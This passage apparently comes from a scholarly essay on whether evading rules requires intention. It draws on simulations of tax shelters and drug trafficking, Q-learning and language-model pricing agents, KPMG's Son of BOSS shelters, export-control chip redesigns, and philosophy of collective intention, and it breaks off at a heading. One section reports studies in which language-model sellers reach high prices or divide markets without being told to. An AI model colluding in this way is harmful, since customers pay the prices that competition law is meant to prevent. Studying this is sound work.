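In the first of their three main experiments, Hemberg and colleagues did 100 separate runs of 100 generations each. The audit sheets could give points to three kinds of suspicious transaction but not to iBOB. The schemes usually began with something cruder, such as swapping the hotel for a promissory note, and iBOB took over only after the audit sheets had evolved to penalise this. It appeared in 34 per cent of the runs, and the researchers expected it to appear in most of the others given more generations. In the second experiment, the sheets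 could also give points to iBOB, so they covered every profitable trick the programs had, and evasion failed from the start.

In the third experiment, which lies between these two, the sheets could detect iBOB, but the researchers forced each sheet to give zero points to one kind of transaction. The two populations then adapted to each other in a cycle that continued indefinitely. Whenever most sheets gave zero points to the same kind of transaction, schemes that used it spread quickly, and the sheets caught up more slowly. Hemberg and colleagues say that this mirrors real audits, but also that they designed the experiment to produce the cycle.

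Each scheme in the population is a list of numbers with no aim of its own. The researchers put the goal of saving tax without attracting an audit into the formula. Selection then produced a way around the audit rules that no program had planned, much as the selection-based account would predict.

The researchers also wrote the list of possible moves. The grammar for iBOB has five parties and ten assets, which allows 2,500 transactions, including absurd ones that the simulator rejects, such as a sale to oneself. Jones's partnerships and trust are in place before the run begins, so the search doesn't have to create them, which is the step that random variation handles worst. Hemberg and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the grammar reflects the algorithm's inability to find good solutions unaided.

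The researchers also tried a longer chain of partnerships, hoping to discover new schemes. The search found a close relative of iBOB and never settled on a similar-looking sequence that saves no tax. This shows that the score can be used to separate useful schemes from useless ones, but the researchers had predicted the scheme the search found, so the result does not show that the search can invent one nobody had thought of.

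### Traffickers that reroute

The next programs are designed to seek profit and to react when the police interfere. *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) describes NarcoLogic, a simulation of cocaine moving north through Central America in 180 monthly steps. The researchers built it to explain why decades of seizures had spread the trade over a wider area without stopping it.

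NarcoLogic has traffickers at two levels. Local groups, each fixed at one place, buy cocaine from suppliers and decide how to divide it among the next buyers along the route. Above them, two competing cartels choose which places to use. A single police agent patrols the stretches of route where it expects to seize the most cocaine, and its capacity grows when it seizes more than its target.

A local group weighs the price at the next stop against the cost of transport and the risk of losing the load. In the baseline version, it estimates the risk on a route as

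(seizures so far + 2) ÷ (months so far + 2.5).

The estimate starts at 0.8. It falls to 0.16 after ten months without a seizure, and a seizure in the eleventh month raises it to 0.22. The groups also exaggerate the appeal of routes with outstanding profits, as people tend to do. A cartel follows a cruder rule, comparing its total losses each month with a tolerance, a set fraction of its best profit on any shipment. If losses exceed the tolerance, it opens new places and steers shipments away from the ones the police hit. Otherwise it drops the riskiest places, since a route with fewer middlemen leaves more profit for each.

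These rules ensure that traffickers move after heavy losses, but where and when they move emerges from the simulation. The simulated trade began on long, direct routes to the north, which were the most profitable and the easiest to intercept. It then shifted south to shorter hops, as the real trade did. In each new area, it concentrated in one or a few places, then scattered into many as seizures mounted. With more capacity, the simulated police seized more cocaine, but the number of active trafficking places did not fall.

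Magliocca and colleagues compared the simulation with a US government database of known cocaine shipments. In five of the eight areas with usable records, the simulated and recorded flows rose and fell together to a statistically significant degree. The researchers had tuned the model to records from six of the eight areas, which makes the match weaker evidence for the model. But the five included both areas left out of the tuning, Colón in Honduras and Atlántico Sur in Nicaragua. The model did worst in Petén, in northern Guatemala.

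The most useful test for the question of intentions removed the cartels from the model. The local groups still sought profit and avoided risk, but each knew only about its own neighbours. Outside Petén, this version produced cocaine flows that were too small, too late or absent. Cocaine never reached remote areas such as Darién in Panama, where the route was safer but longer and more expensive, so only someone who could see losses across the whole network had reason to use it. In this model, a participant that plans for the whole network therefore changes the outcome. The comparison is a little unfair to the local groups, however, because without cartels they had no way to learn from distant groups, whereas real smugglers hear about one another's successes and copy them.

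The researchers conclude that trafficking is so widespread *because* of interdiction. The simulation supports this for where trafficking happens, but it is much weaker evidence about the quantity of cocaine. The model took the total entering the region from official estimates, so seizures by the simulated police did not change the next month's supply.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

In the experiments described so far, the researchers either gave the programs nothing to evade or wrote the risk of getting caught into their goals. Experiments on pricing algorithms do neither. Competition law forbids rival firms to agree on high prices, but it has more difficulty with high prices that arise without an agreement. Economists have worried since about 2015 that pricing software might reach such prices by itself, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). If it did,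 customers would pay the high prices that the law was meant to prevent, and the law might not apply.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave the worry its best-known demonstration. Two simulated firms sell competing products and set prices at the same moment, round after round, from a list of 15. Each uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each price, given the two prices in the previous round. After every round it revises one entry:

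new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round).

At first the program often tries prices at random, and over time it settles on those with the highest estimated profit. It has no information about competition law and cannot send messages to its rival. The researchers gave it only one goal, its own profit. The programs consistently learned to charge more than competing firms would.

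Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The rival cut its own price in response, and both prices gradually climbed back. The researchers interpreted this as punishment, which human cartels use to keep their members in line. If they were right, the programs had learned a strategy for defending high prices as well as how to set them.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. The pairs' prices averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the level a monopolist would choose. They then switched off learning and examined what each program had learned.

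| Test by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price for one round | The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and both returned to their old pattern in 1,006 |
| Force one seller to *raise* its price for one round | The rival cut its price in 960 pairs |
| Match each seller with a stranger from another run | The average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on the scale |
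| Calculate each seller's best response to its partner | Departing from the usual price would raise profit by 17.5 per cent on average |

The first result confirms what Calvano and colleagues saw, but the others undermine their explanation. A punishment that also falls on a rival who raises its price is a strange way to defend high prices, though Lopes de Moraes and De Losso grant that this result alone does not rule out punishment. In about nine pairs out of ten, the two tables led back to the same pattern of prices from any starting point, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. The last test is the most damaging. A one-round price cut usually loses money, but in all but one of the pairs at least one seller could have gained from a better-chosen departure. The high prices last because nothing in the programs' experience leads either of them to try the most profitable move,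 which would break the pattern. The smuggling route goes untried for the same reason.

Other research supports this. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) finds that some learning programs reach high prices even with too little memory to threaten anyone, if they explore too little. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves this mathematically for Q-learning with limited experimentation, giving conditions under which high prices persist for any number of firms and a minimum probability that they will arise. Once experimentation ends, the firms remain at those prices. By contrast, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that Q-learning programs with enough random exploration do not collude. High prices therefore depend on a setting that the programmer chooses, perhaps without considering its effect on competition.

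Calvano and his co-authors have since called such collusion "genuine", in contrast to the "spurious" kind in which programs merely fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. The new tests support the second description. Customers pay the high price either way, but the distinction matters a good deal to a regulator, because two programs that settled on high prices together may abandon them when one firm changes its software. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had not trained together and let them go on learning, the extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 per cent of the most they could have made by colluding, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

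More recent experiments use language models as sellers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues, who asked whether such sellers would reach high prices without anyone instructing or intending them to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models ran profit-seeking firms and could remember earlier rounds. The firms divided the market by specialising in different goods, although they could not communicate directly. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies test identical or nearly identical sellers in very simple markets. It finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one seller is less patient than the other, because the impatient seller has more to gain from undercutting now.

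Language models are also a less clean test of whether a market can circumvent rules without human intentions. A Q-learning program starts with a table of numbers and no information about business. Developers train language models on human writing, which includes a great deal about cartels and price wars, so a model that divides a market without instructions to collude may still be reusing a plan that people once devised.

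### From simulated markets to real ones

The Q-learning sellers are the clearest proof that a market can get round a rule without anybody in it meaning to. No mind directs the pair, neither program represents the joint outcome, and neither can intend to evade a law it has no information about. Yet together they produce the prices that the law exists to prevent. The proof is narrower than it may seem, because someone still programmed each seller to pursue profit, and whether that amounts to an aim is a separate question.

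It is unclear how often real markets work this way. Automated pricing is common. *Institutional AI* cites evidence that repricing software is widespread on Amazon's marketplace, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that Delta Airlines uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. But *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that Q-learning, the subject of most of the experiments, is particularly important or widespread in actual pricing. Prices could also be high in a market that uses software because firms chose the software hoping it would raise them.

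NarcoLogic is the only simulation of evasion that has been compared directly with records of real trade, and it matched them better when it included planners. Even a close match would not show how traffickers think, because several different sets of decision rules might produce the same routes across Central America, just as Becker's rational and irrational households produced the same fall in demand.

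All these programs except the language models also chose from a list that somebody else had written: prices on a grid, transactions in a grammar, or places on a map. In contrast, someone had to think of putting sacks of corn in living rooms in Ludlow, and of the Son of BOSS tax shelter, because no law listed either as an option.

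## How traffickers, lawyers and bankers design ways round rules

Son of BOSS was a deliberately designed tax shelter, and investigators later obtained many of its designers' papers. It is the best documented of three cases in which people studied a rule, or how officials enforced it, and designed a way round it. The other two are the sale of American computer chips to China and the smuggling of cocaine.

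### BOSS and Son of BOSS

BOSS stands for Bond and Option Sales Strategy. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers sold it to clients who wanted a tax loss to set against other income. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, set out a typical version in *Tax Avoidance Using Distributions of Encumbered Property* (1999):

1. The taxpayers' partnership pays $100 into a new foreign company in return for its common stock.
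2. The company borrows from a bank, buys securities worth as much as the loan, and pledges them to the bank.
3. The company hands pledged securities worth $100 to the partnership, which leaves the common stock worth nothing.
4. The partnership treats this handover as worth zero for tax purposes, because of the bank's claim on the securities, and reports a loss of $100 on the stock.
5. The company repays the bank out of its other assets.

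The taxpayers have their $100 back in securities, and they also have a tax loss of $100.

Son of BOSS is a family of tax schemes. In the first version that the IRS described in *Tax Avoidance Using Artificially High Basis* (2000), a lender gives a taxpayer $3,000 in cash. The loan agreement states a principal of only $2,000 and makes up the difference with an inflated interest rate. The taxpayer puts the $3,000 into a partnership, which takes over the debt. He then claims a basis (the amount he may subtract from the sale price) of $3,000 − $2,000, or $1,000, in his share of the partnership. The share is worth almost nothing, because the partnership also owes the inflated interest. When he sells it, he reports a $1,000 loss that he never suffered.

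The new scheme closely resembled the old one. In both, the taxpayer inflated his basis by leaving part of a debt's effect out of the calculation. The main change was to move the inflated basis from company stock to a share in a partnership, where different sections of the tax code apply.

The court record in *Kornman & Associates Inc v. United States of America* (2008), a decision of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes one such tax shelter from start to finish. Gary Kornman was a lawyer who marketed tax shelters. In late December 1999 his family trust deposited $2 million with a broker, borrowed Treasury notes and sold them for $102.5 million. The trust passed the account, with the obligation to return the notes, through two partnerships that Kornman controlled. One partnership then sold its interest in the other to a man who worked for Kornman, in exchange for a $1.8 million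 promissory note. In calculating its loss on the sale, the partnership counted the $104.5 million in the account but not the obligation to return the notes, so it reported a loss of $102.7 million when the trades had lost about $200,000.

Kornman had asked this man to be the buyer before he funded the account. A lawyer who helped draft the legal opinion testified that the deal's designers had worked out the plan nearly a year ahead.

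That testimony complicates the usual history of Son of BOSS, because at least two versions were ready before the IRS issued its notice against BOSS. The notice is dated 27 December 1999, the day Kornman's trust sold the borrowed notes, and the accounting firm KPMG had approved its own version the previous summer. The designers of these versions meant to get round the tax code's limits on deductible losses, and cannot have been responding to the notice. Yet in *The Settlement Initiative for Investors in a Variety of Bond and Option* (2006), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reports the view of IRS officials that promoters devised Son of BOSS to get round the notice. Hemberg and colleagues, who built the STEALTH simulator, give much the same account. The notice may well have sent customers from BOSS to its successor, and promoters may have designed later versions in response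 to it.

### The economic substance doctrine

American courts can reject the result of these schemes under the *economic substance doctrine*, even though promoters could cite a provision of the tax code for each step. The doctrine requires a transaction to do something besides save tax. It grew out of *Gregory v. Helvering*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court refused to recognise a company that a taxpayer had set up for a few days to turn a dividend into a more lightly taxed capital gain. Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code in 2010 as a two-part test. The transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it, in both cases apart from its effect on federal income tax.

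An official can often settle the first part from the accounts. The second depends on what the taxpayer wanted, so the law has to distinguish an intention to evade from other aims. In its two notices the IRS relied on the first part, holding that a loss counts only if it is "bona fide and reflects actual economic consequences".

Another version of Son of BOSS used options. The taxpayer bought an option for $1,000, sold a nearly identical one for slightly less, and put both into a partnership. He then counted the cost of the first and ignored his obligation under the second. In a judgment reproduced by Tax Notes, buyers of this version relied on a 1975 ruling that an obligation that may never fall due is not a liability. The court rejected this theory because a higher court had reaffirmed the economic substance doctrine. The Fifth Circuit ruled against Kornman without relying on the doctrine,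 holding that the duty to return borrowed notes was an ordinary liability. Counting that liability eliminated the loss.

The economic substance doctrine is hard to design around because it sets no numerical threshold. The law firm Patterson Belknap reports in *Gimme Shelter But One With Economic Substance* that a federal appeals court declined in 2016 to say how much chance of profit a transaction must offer, and held only that an "extremely low" chance is too little. Unlike a householder in Ludlow, who could stop at nine windows and be sure of owing no window tax, a shelter designer has to guess how much real risk will satisfy a judge.

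### Inside KPMG

Emails and memos from KPMG show designers making that guess. The minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published them in *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003). KPMG denied at the time that it promoted tax shelters. It later admitted taking deliberate steps to hide them from the IRS, according to an IRS statement quoted by HCPLive.

KPMG sold three tax shelters in succession, FLIP, OPIS and BLIPS, and designed each new one to replace the last. BLIPS was KPMG's version of Son of BOSS. The IRS issued no notice against any of the three until September 2000, so KPMG replaced FLIP because of concerns inside the firm. The head of the department that vetted new products decided that KPMG should stop marketing FLIP. Colleagues had found several faults in it, including that the client had to buy a warrant at a price that "no one in his right mind" would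 pay. A KPMG tax specialist and a former colleague at the investment firm Presidio spent about six weeks on the problem and concluded that any new product needed more economic risk. A client who might really make or lose money can more plausibly claim a purpose other than saving tax.

BLIPS still carried very little risk. In May 1999 the specialist reviewing it warned that the chance of a profit was remote, and in July he calculated that its currency trades would have to return 240 per cent a year to break even. A second reviewer never accepted KPMG's explanation of who was really borrowing the money. The head of the firm's Washington tax practice asked whether it was "being paid enough to offset the risks of potential litigation". He recommended a high fee because the IRS would clearly regard the deal as a tax shelter. KPMG approved BLIPS and sold it to 186 people, who claimed losses of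 $4.4 billion.

The client's purpose mattered under the law, so KPMG's standard opinion letter stated that the client had independently reviewed the investment and believed that it offered a reasonable opportunity for profit. KPMG wrote this statement without consulting clients, and in some cases refused to let them alter it. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what any client believed, but it strongly suggests that KPMG knew what the rule required.

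KPMG never registered OPIS as a tax shelter. A 1998 memo had advised the firm not to, although its author assumed that the law required registration. An average sale would bring in $360,000 in fees and risk a penalty of at most $31,000, the IRS was barely enforcing the requirement, and no competitor was complying.

Bankers also took part knowingly. For each deal in the BLIPS tax shelter, a bank lent tens of millions of dollars to a shell company, which had to keep 101 per cent of the loan on deposit as collateral. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded from documents and interviews that the banks knew these loans made little sense apart from the tax savings.

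### Chips made to fit the thresholds

Chip makers have openly designed products to get round a rule. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to export a chip to China if it reached two thresholds, one for computing performance and one, set at 600 gigabytes a second, for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, which many companies used to train AI systems, reached both. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same chip with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia said publicly that the A800 met the government's test.

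A year later the department dropped the limit on connections and adopted a measure called total processing performance. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

148 × 16 = 2,368.

The threshold that applied to a chip of the H20's size was 2,400. Nvidia also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, a far more powerful chip that the rule blocked. The department had set no limit on memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a trained AI system. The H20 is thus a clear example of a nearest unblocked strategy, because Nvidia reduced what the rule measured to just below the threshold and kept or improved the chip's other features.

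Nobody broke the law by selling these chips, and whether the sales were circumvention depends on what the department meant to prevent. Nvidia could argue that a government that publishes a threshold permits whatever falls below it. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, took the other view in December 2023, when she warned companies that she would promptly control any chip they redesigned to get around the threshold. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed. In January 2026 the department eased its policy by agreeing to consider licences for stronger chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. This time it also capped memory speed.

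Smugglers disguise a chip's destination rather than altering the chip. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips using false shipping papers. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. A false label is much stronger evidence of an intention to evade than a slower chip is, because the chip has legitimate uses and the label serves only to deceive inspectors.

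### What smugglers told researchers

Cocaine smugglers cannot stay under a legal threshold, because the ban has none, so they look for gaps in the policing. For *Drug Smugglers on Drug Smuggling* (2008), the criminologists Scott Decker and Margaret Townsend Chapman interviewed 34 people held in US federal prisons for smuggling. The prisoners described weighing the risks of different routes, and switching routes, vessels and methods of concealment as enforcement changed. These changes were mostly modest, since the drug and the buyers stayed the same.

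The political scientist Michael Kenney drew on interviews with officials and former traffickers for *From Pablo to Osama* (2007). He found that Colombian smuggling groups tried to work out what had gone wrong after a seizure, followed press reports and court cases to learn how the police operated, and passed the lessons on. Kenney calls the contest "competitive adaptation" because the police were learning too.

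Interviews are weaker evidence than KPMG's emails, because a prisoner looking back over his career may remember a lucky change of route as a shrewd one. But in both books, smugglers who are still free learn from the arrests of others. This matters for the selection-based account, because in the earlier example of three smuggling routes, an arrest only removed a smuggler.

### Elster's test

In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster says that evolution, unlike an engineer, cannot learn from failures what to change. This is one of several differences he finds between selection and intentional choice. He pictures a population of organisms as a machine that receives small random mutations and accepts each one that improves reproduction. It stops when every small change available would make matters worse. Elster calls this point a *local maximum*, which may be far from the *global maximum*, the best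 point of all.

Such a machine cannot do two things that people can. The first is *waiting*, which means turning down an improvement to keep a better one within reach. Suppose that form B of a protein is better than form A, and C is better still. One mutation can turn A into either B or C, but none can turn B into C. If B arises first, selection spreads it and C is lost. The second thing is an *indirect strategy*, which means accepting a change for the worse because it makes a much better one possible. Suppose instead that B is worse than A, and that C, the best of the three, can arise only from B. Selection eliminates B, so C never arises. Elster's everyday example of an indirect strategy is investment. His example of waiting is the patent system, which slows the spread of today's inventions so that there will be more to spread later.

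Kornman's trades look like an indirect strategy. The early steps cost money and saved no tax, and another lawyer testified that without the final sale there would have been no large loss to report. Even after that sale, the trust used only about $2.4 million of the loss to offset gains in 2000 and 2001, and it carried the remaining $100 million or so forward.

However, a scheme with many steps does not prove foresight. STEALTH produced such schemes by selection, scoring only the finished sequence. A fairer use of the test is to compare successive versions of a scheme and ask whether its designers ever accepted a worse one to reach a better one. KPMG's three shelters show no such step. By the firm's own figures, FLIP earned it about $17 million, OPIS $28 million and BLIPS $53 million, so a process that accepted only improvements could have produced the same sequence. The evidence that KPMG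 did so deliberately comes from its emails.

KPMG made sacrifices before each product went on sale. It paid about a dozen full-time staff at a Tax Innovation Center, and a new product could take six months of specialists' time before it earned a fee. Nvidia likewise had to design and manufacture the H20 before it could sell one, and it warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges when the government intervened. A smuggler who changes boats after a seizure makes the sort of small improvement that selection could also produce, but running an honest export business for a year before hiding anything in its cargo is not that sort of improvement.

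There is less evidence of waiting. When the head of KPMG's tax practice heard that the tax shelter BLIPS might need another month of review, he replied that a month was "far too long". The firm sold the shelter although its own reviewers expected the IRS to attack it, taking the gain early and leaving the cost for later. To pass Elster's test, it would have had to do the reverse and accept a cost now for a later gain. KPMG's partners had at least compared the early gain with the later cost, which selection cannot do.

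Elster's test is only a presumption for cases without specific evidence. He accepts that selection can sometimes pass beyond a local maximum by chance, for instance when the environment changes. He thinks a biologist may presume that an organism's feature could not be slightly improved, whereas a person's failure to find the best option needs explaining.

Another of his contrasts fits KPMG better than waiting or indirect strategies do. He compares mutations to misprints in a book. Breaking the typesetter's glasses will produce more misprints, but nobody can arrange for more of the ones that happen to correct the author's mistakes. KPMG could come close to arranging this, because the form on which its staff submitted ideas asked how the client would save money, who would buy the product and what fee it would bring. The Innovation Center set a target of 150 such ideas for 2001 and had 122 by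 the end of May. KPMG was therefore selecting among tax schemes that people had already designed with the goal in mind.

### Inventors and copiers

Most people who took part in the Son of BOSS tax shelter did not design any part of it. The IRS investigated 36 promoters and identified thousands of potential investors, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. By March 2005, 1,039 of the investors had agreed to pay a total of more than $2.7 billion. The law firm Sidley Austin Brown & Wood issued more than 600 opinion letters supporting 13 questionable products, and the letters it sent to BLIPS clients were nearly identical.

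The criminologist John Braithwaite argues in *Markets in Vice, Markets in Virtue* (2005) that supply drives this market more than demand does. He says a few skilled advisers devise aggressive schemes for rich clients, and less skilled promoters then copy the schemes and sell them more widely. The findings of the KPMG inquiry are consistent with this. In a statement released with the report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Senator Carl Levin said the industry was driven by advisers "cooking up one complex scheme after another" that no client had requested. KPMG's telemarketers called thousands of companies to sell a fourth shelter, SC2.

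A single firm can both invent schemes and copy them. KPMG's staff told investigators that the firm had begun to mass-market tax products partly because its rivals were making money from them. PricewaterhouseCoopers and Wachovia Bank also sold the FLIP tax shelter, and two former KPMG partners ran Presidio, which helped to develop another shelter, BLIPS. The designer drug trade has a similar division of labour, in which a few chemists alter banned molecules for many dealers to sell. In shadow banking, too, a few banks worked out how to hold loans outside capital rules, and others followed.

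The buyers' intentions are less clear. They wanted to pay less tax, and in a sample of 41 settled cases they had spent an average of about $400,000 on fees and other costs. But the Subcommittee doubted that many BLIPS clients understood the transactions, and some later sued KPMG for selling them an illegal shelter. Clients who did not understand the shelter intended to save tax but did not know which rule it was designed to get round, so the intention to evade a particular rule belonged mainly to the promoters.

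In the smuggling example, newcomers copied smugglers who had got through, but few BLIPS buyers can have known whether anyone's deduction would survive an audit. KPMG sold BLIPS to all 186 buyers in about a year, and the IRS usually has three years to examine a return. The buyers relied on KPMG's reputation and its opinion letters. This kind of copying favours schemes that sell well, whether or not they work.

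### Failed schemes and missing records

Supporters of the selection-based account can reply that failed schemes leave few records, so the successful ones look more far-sighted than they were, just as the survivors among Alchian's coin-tossers would look skilful. KPMG had more than 500 active tax products, and the Subcommittee chose three of its four case studies from the list of top earners. Even if the firm had designed its products at random, a few would probably have sold well, and an investigator who read only their files would have found plenty of clever reasoning.

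The reply is right about skill, since the sales of BLIPS do not show that its designers were better than people whose ideas failed. But it weakens the evidence of intention much less. KPMG's partners wrote their emails about BLIPS before they could know how it would sell, and Kornman's advisers drew up their plan long before the trades. Success could not have influenced those records in the way it might influence a retired smuggler's memories.

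The reply is also wrong about which schemes leave records. Senate staff could study BLIPS closely because the IRS had already found and disallowed it. Decker and Chapman met their smugglers in prison, and prosecutors describe the chip shipments they have traced. The missing cases are mostly schemes that nobody has detected and ideas that were dropped early. Undetected designers may have been more careful than the ones who were caught, or just luckier, and the surviving evidence doesn't show which.

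The designers who were caught had thought about the consequences but often misjudged them. The OPIS memo put the most KPMG could lose on an average sale at $31,000. In 2005 the firm agreed to pay $456 million to avoid prosecution over its tax shelters, more than three times the $124 million it told the Senate it had earned from FLIP, OPIS, BLIPS and SC2 together.

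## Whether many separate intentions add up to a plan

A smuggler who intends to get his own shipment past a rule intends to evade it. Intending that the whole trade survive the rule is a much larger aim, and the two can conflict. The price of a smuggler's cargo rises when the police arrest his rivals, so he may inform on them if he cares only about his own shipments. If he wanted the trade to survive, he would have reason to warn them. Yet when enough people intend to get their own shipments through, the trade may survive as though they all intended it to. The *aggregated-intention account*, which treats circumvention as the sum of many people's deliberate acts of evasion, has to explain how this happens.

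### Order without a designer

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design" (quoted in Tieffenbach 2013, *Invisible-hand explanations*). The economist Friedrich Hayek built much of his defence of markets on this idea. He thought markets coordinate people's plans by drawing on more knowledge than any planner could collect. An *invisible-hand explanation*, named after Adam Smith's phrase, explains how many separate actions produce an orderly social outcome that no one designed.

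In *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1994), the philosopher Robert Nozick describes two processes that can produce such an outcome. A filtering process eliminates whatever does not fit a pattern. In an equilibrium process, each part adjusts to its surroundings and so changes the surroundings of its neighbours. Arrests on a watched road filter out smugglers who use it. Smugglers move toward an equilibrium when they leave a crowded bay for the next one and so crowd the people already there. The processes can also combine, because one group's adjustments may act as a filter on another group. For example, customs officers adjust by moving their patrols, and the smugglers they then catch are filtered out.

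Edna Ullmann-Margalit drew a similar distinction in 1978. In her aggregative model, many people's actions add up to a result that none of them foresees or intends. In her evolutionary model, a process like natural selection preserves some social practices and eliminates others. The aggregated-intention account of circumvention fits the aggregative model, and the selection-based account fits the evolutionary one. In *The Invisible Hand and the Cunning of Reason* (1997), she argued that conservatives who cite the invisible hand against social planners confuse the two models. The difference matters because a practice that has outlasted many rivals may have some merit, while a pattern that results from separate choices need not benefit anyone.

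*Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren 1987) gives an example that is both harmful and a case of circumvention. American dealers could legally supply only registered handguns, Curren writes, yet many murderers used guns that the police could not trace to them. Frightened householders bought guns and hid them badly, and burglars stole them. The murders then frightened more householders into buying guns. Police in New Orleans told Curren that in nine out of ten handgun crimes, the person using the gun was not its lawful owner. The householders who supplied this market were obeying the law and wanted only to be safe. Separate intentions can therefore add up to circumvention even when many of the people involved do not intend to evade anything.

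Curren doubts that the evolutionary model is a separate kind of explanation. He argues that a practice survives either because people's uncoordinated actions kept it going or because somebody planned its survival, and that the fate of its rivals is irrelevant. This is right about an individual survivor. In the earlier example of three smuggling routes, a smuggler on route B stayed free because nobody was watching B, whatever happened on A. But selection does explain the mix of survivors. B's share of the trade rose from 8 to 54 per cent because the police arrested people on A, without anyone on B doing anything new.

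### What smugglers may know and want

Philosophers have usually required that the participants in an invisible-hand process not have the overall outcome in mind. Tieffenbach's illustration is a theory of how slavery might end, which the Scottish writer John Millar published in 1771. As estates grew, Millar supposed, owners could no longer watch their slaves closely, and coercion became expensive. Each owner found it cheaper to pay workers according to how much they did. In the end there would be no slaves, though no owner had set out to abolish slavery. (In reality, governments abolished it.)

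Smugglers fit this requirement badly, because most of them can see that a trade survives when people like them keep trading. According to Tieffenbach, the philosopher Leo Zaibert objected that the requirement confines invisible-hand explanations to "societies of fools". Tieffenbach responds by relaxing the requirement in three steps.

Her first revision allows for participants who foresee the outcome, provided it is not among their reasons for acting. A smuggler may read that seizures have not reduced the supply of cocaine, and realise that his own shipments are part of the reason. If he would have made the same trips for the same money without reading it, an explanation of the trade's survival can leave out his knowledge.

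The second revision lets participants aim at the outcome, provided it comes about in a way they did not plan. In a fable by La Fontaine, a farmer tells his lazy sons that treasure is buried in his field. They dig up the whole field and find none, but the digging makes the soil so fertile that they grow rich anyway. They became rich, as they intended, but they did not do so intentionally. Similarly, smugglers who want their trade to survive might each give money to a campaign to legalise it. The campaign might fail, but its rallies might keep the police so busy that the cargoes get through.

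In the last step, which goes furthest, participants can aim at the outcome and bring it about just as they expected. Tieffenbach bases this step on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of conventions. For example, drivers do not much mind which side of the road they use, so long as they all use the same one. Each keeps to the right because he expects the others to, and knows that they expect the same of him. Lewis accepted that a law or an agreement might start the habit, but he argued that a convention needs neither. People can settle on whichever option stands out, often because they chose it last time.

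Smugglers could coordinate without communicating. Suppose the police close the harbour where they meet their buyers, and nobody dares to use a telephone. Only one other harbour on that coast has a deep-water pier. Each smuggler and each buyer guesses that the others will think of it, and a week later the trade has resumed there. All of them wanted the market to reopen, since none could trade without it, and they reasoned correctly about how to reopen it. Still, nobody proposed the new harbour or promised to go there.

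Tieffenbach counts cases like this as the work of an invisible hand. On her final account, participants may act to produce the outcome, as long as each thinks of this as something he is doing himself, not something "we" are doing together.

### The business graduates and their pact

Philosophers have written extensively about the difference between "I intend" and "we intend". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* introduces the problem by asking what separates people who act together from people whose actions merely add up. Searle (2010), in *Collective Intentions and Actions*, an essay first published in 1990, holds that a *joint intention* ("we intend") is basic and cannot be analysed into a set of individual intentions ("I intend"), even intentions to do the same thing.

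Searle imagines business-school graduates who have learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each believes that the best way to help humanity is to pursue his own selfish interests, sets out to help humanity that way, and knows that the others have the same plan. Even so, Searle says, they are not acting together. In a second version, the graduates make a pact on graduation day to help humanity together, each by pursuing his own interests. They may then do exactly what they would have done without the pact, but now they have a joint intention.

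A thousand smugglers might each resolve to keep a trade alive by running his own cargoes well, knowing that the rest have resolved the same. If they met and swore to do it together, their boats might still follow the same routes. But the philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that a joint commitment gives each party the standing to rebuke another who breaks it. On that view, the others could rebuke a smuggler who broke the pact by retiring, whereas without the pact he would have let nobody down.

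The people who converged on the new harbour each went only on the assumption that the others would, but Tieffenbach uses a case from Kay Mathiesen to argue that this does not make their action joint. Susan and Bill hate each other. Each goes to a play because the other is going, in order to spoil the other's evening, and both know all this. Their intentions depend on each other as closely as the drivers' do, but it would be odd for either to say "we intend to go to the play".

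This shows that mutual dependence is not enough for a joint intention, but it doesn't show what else is needed. Zaibert complains in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality* that Searle gives little help here, since he mainly tells readers that the capacity for such intentions is innate and irreducible. If Zaibert is right, Tieffenbach has replaced one blurred boundary, between intended and unintended outcomes, with another. But her boundary is easier to apply, because pacts involve meetings, promises and complaints about broken promises, which leave more evidence than any unstated intention a smuggler may have had.

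### Whether the invisible hand becomes too easy to find

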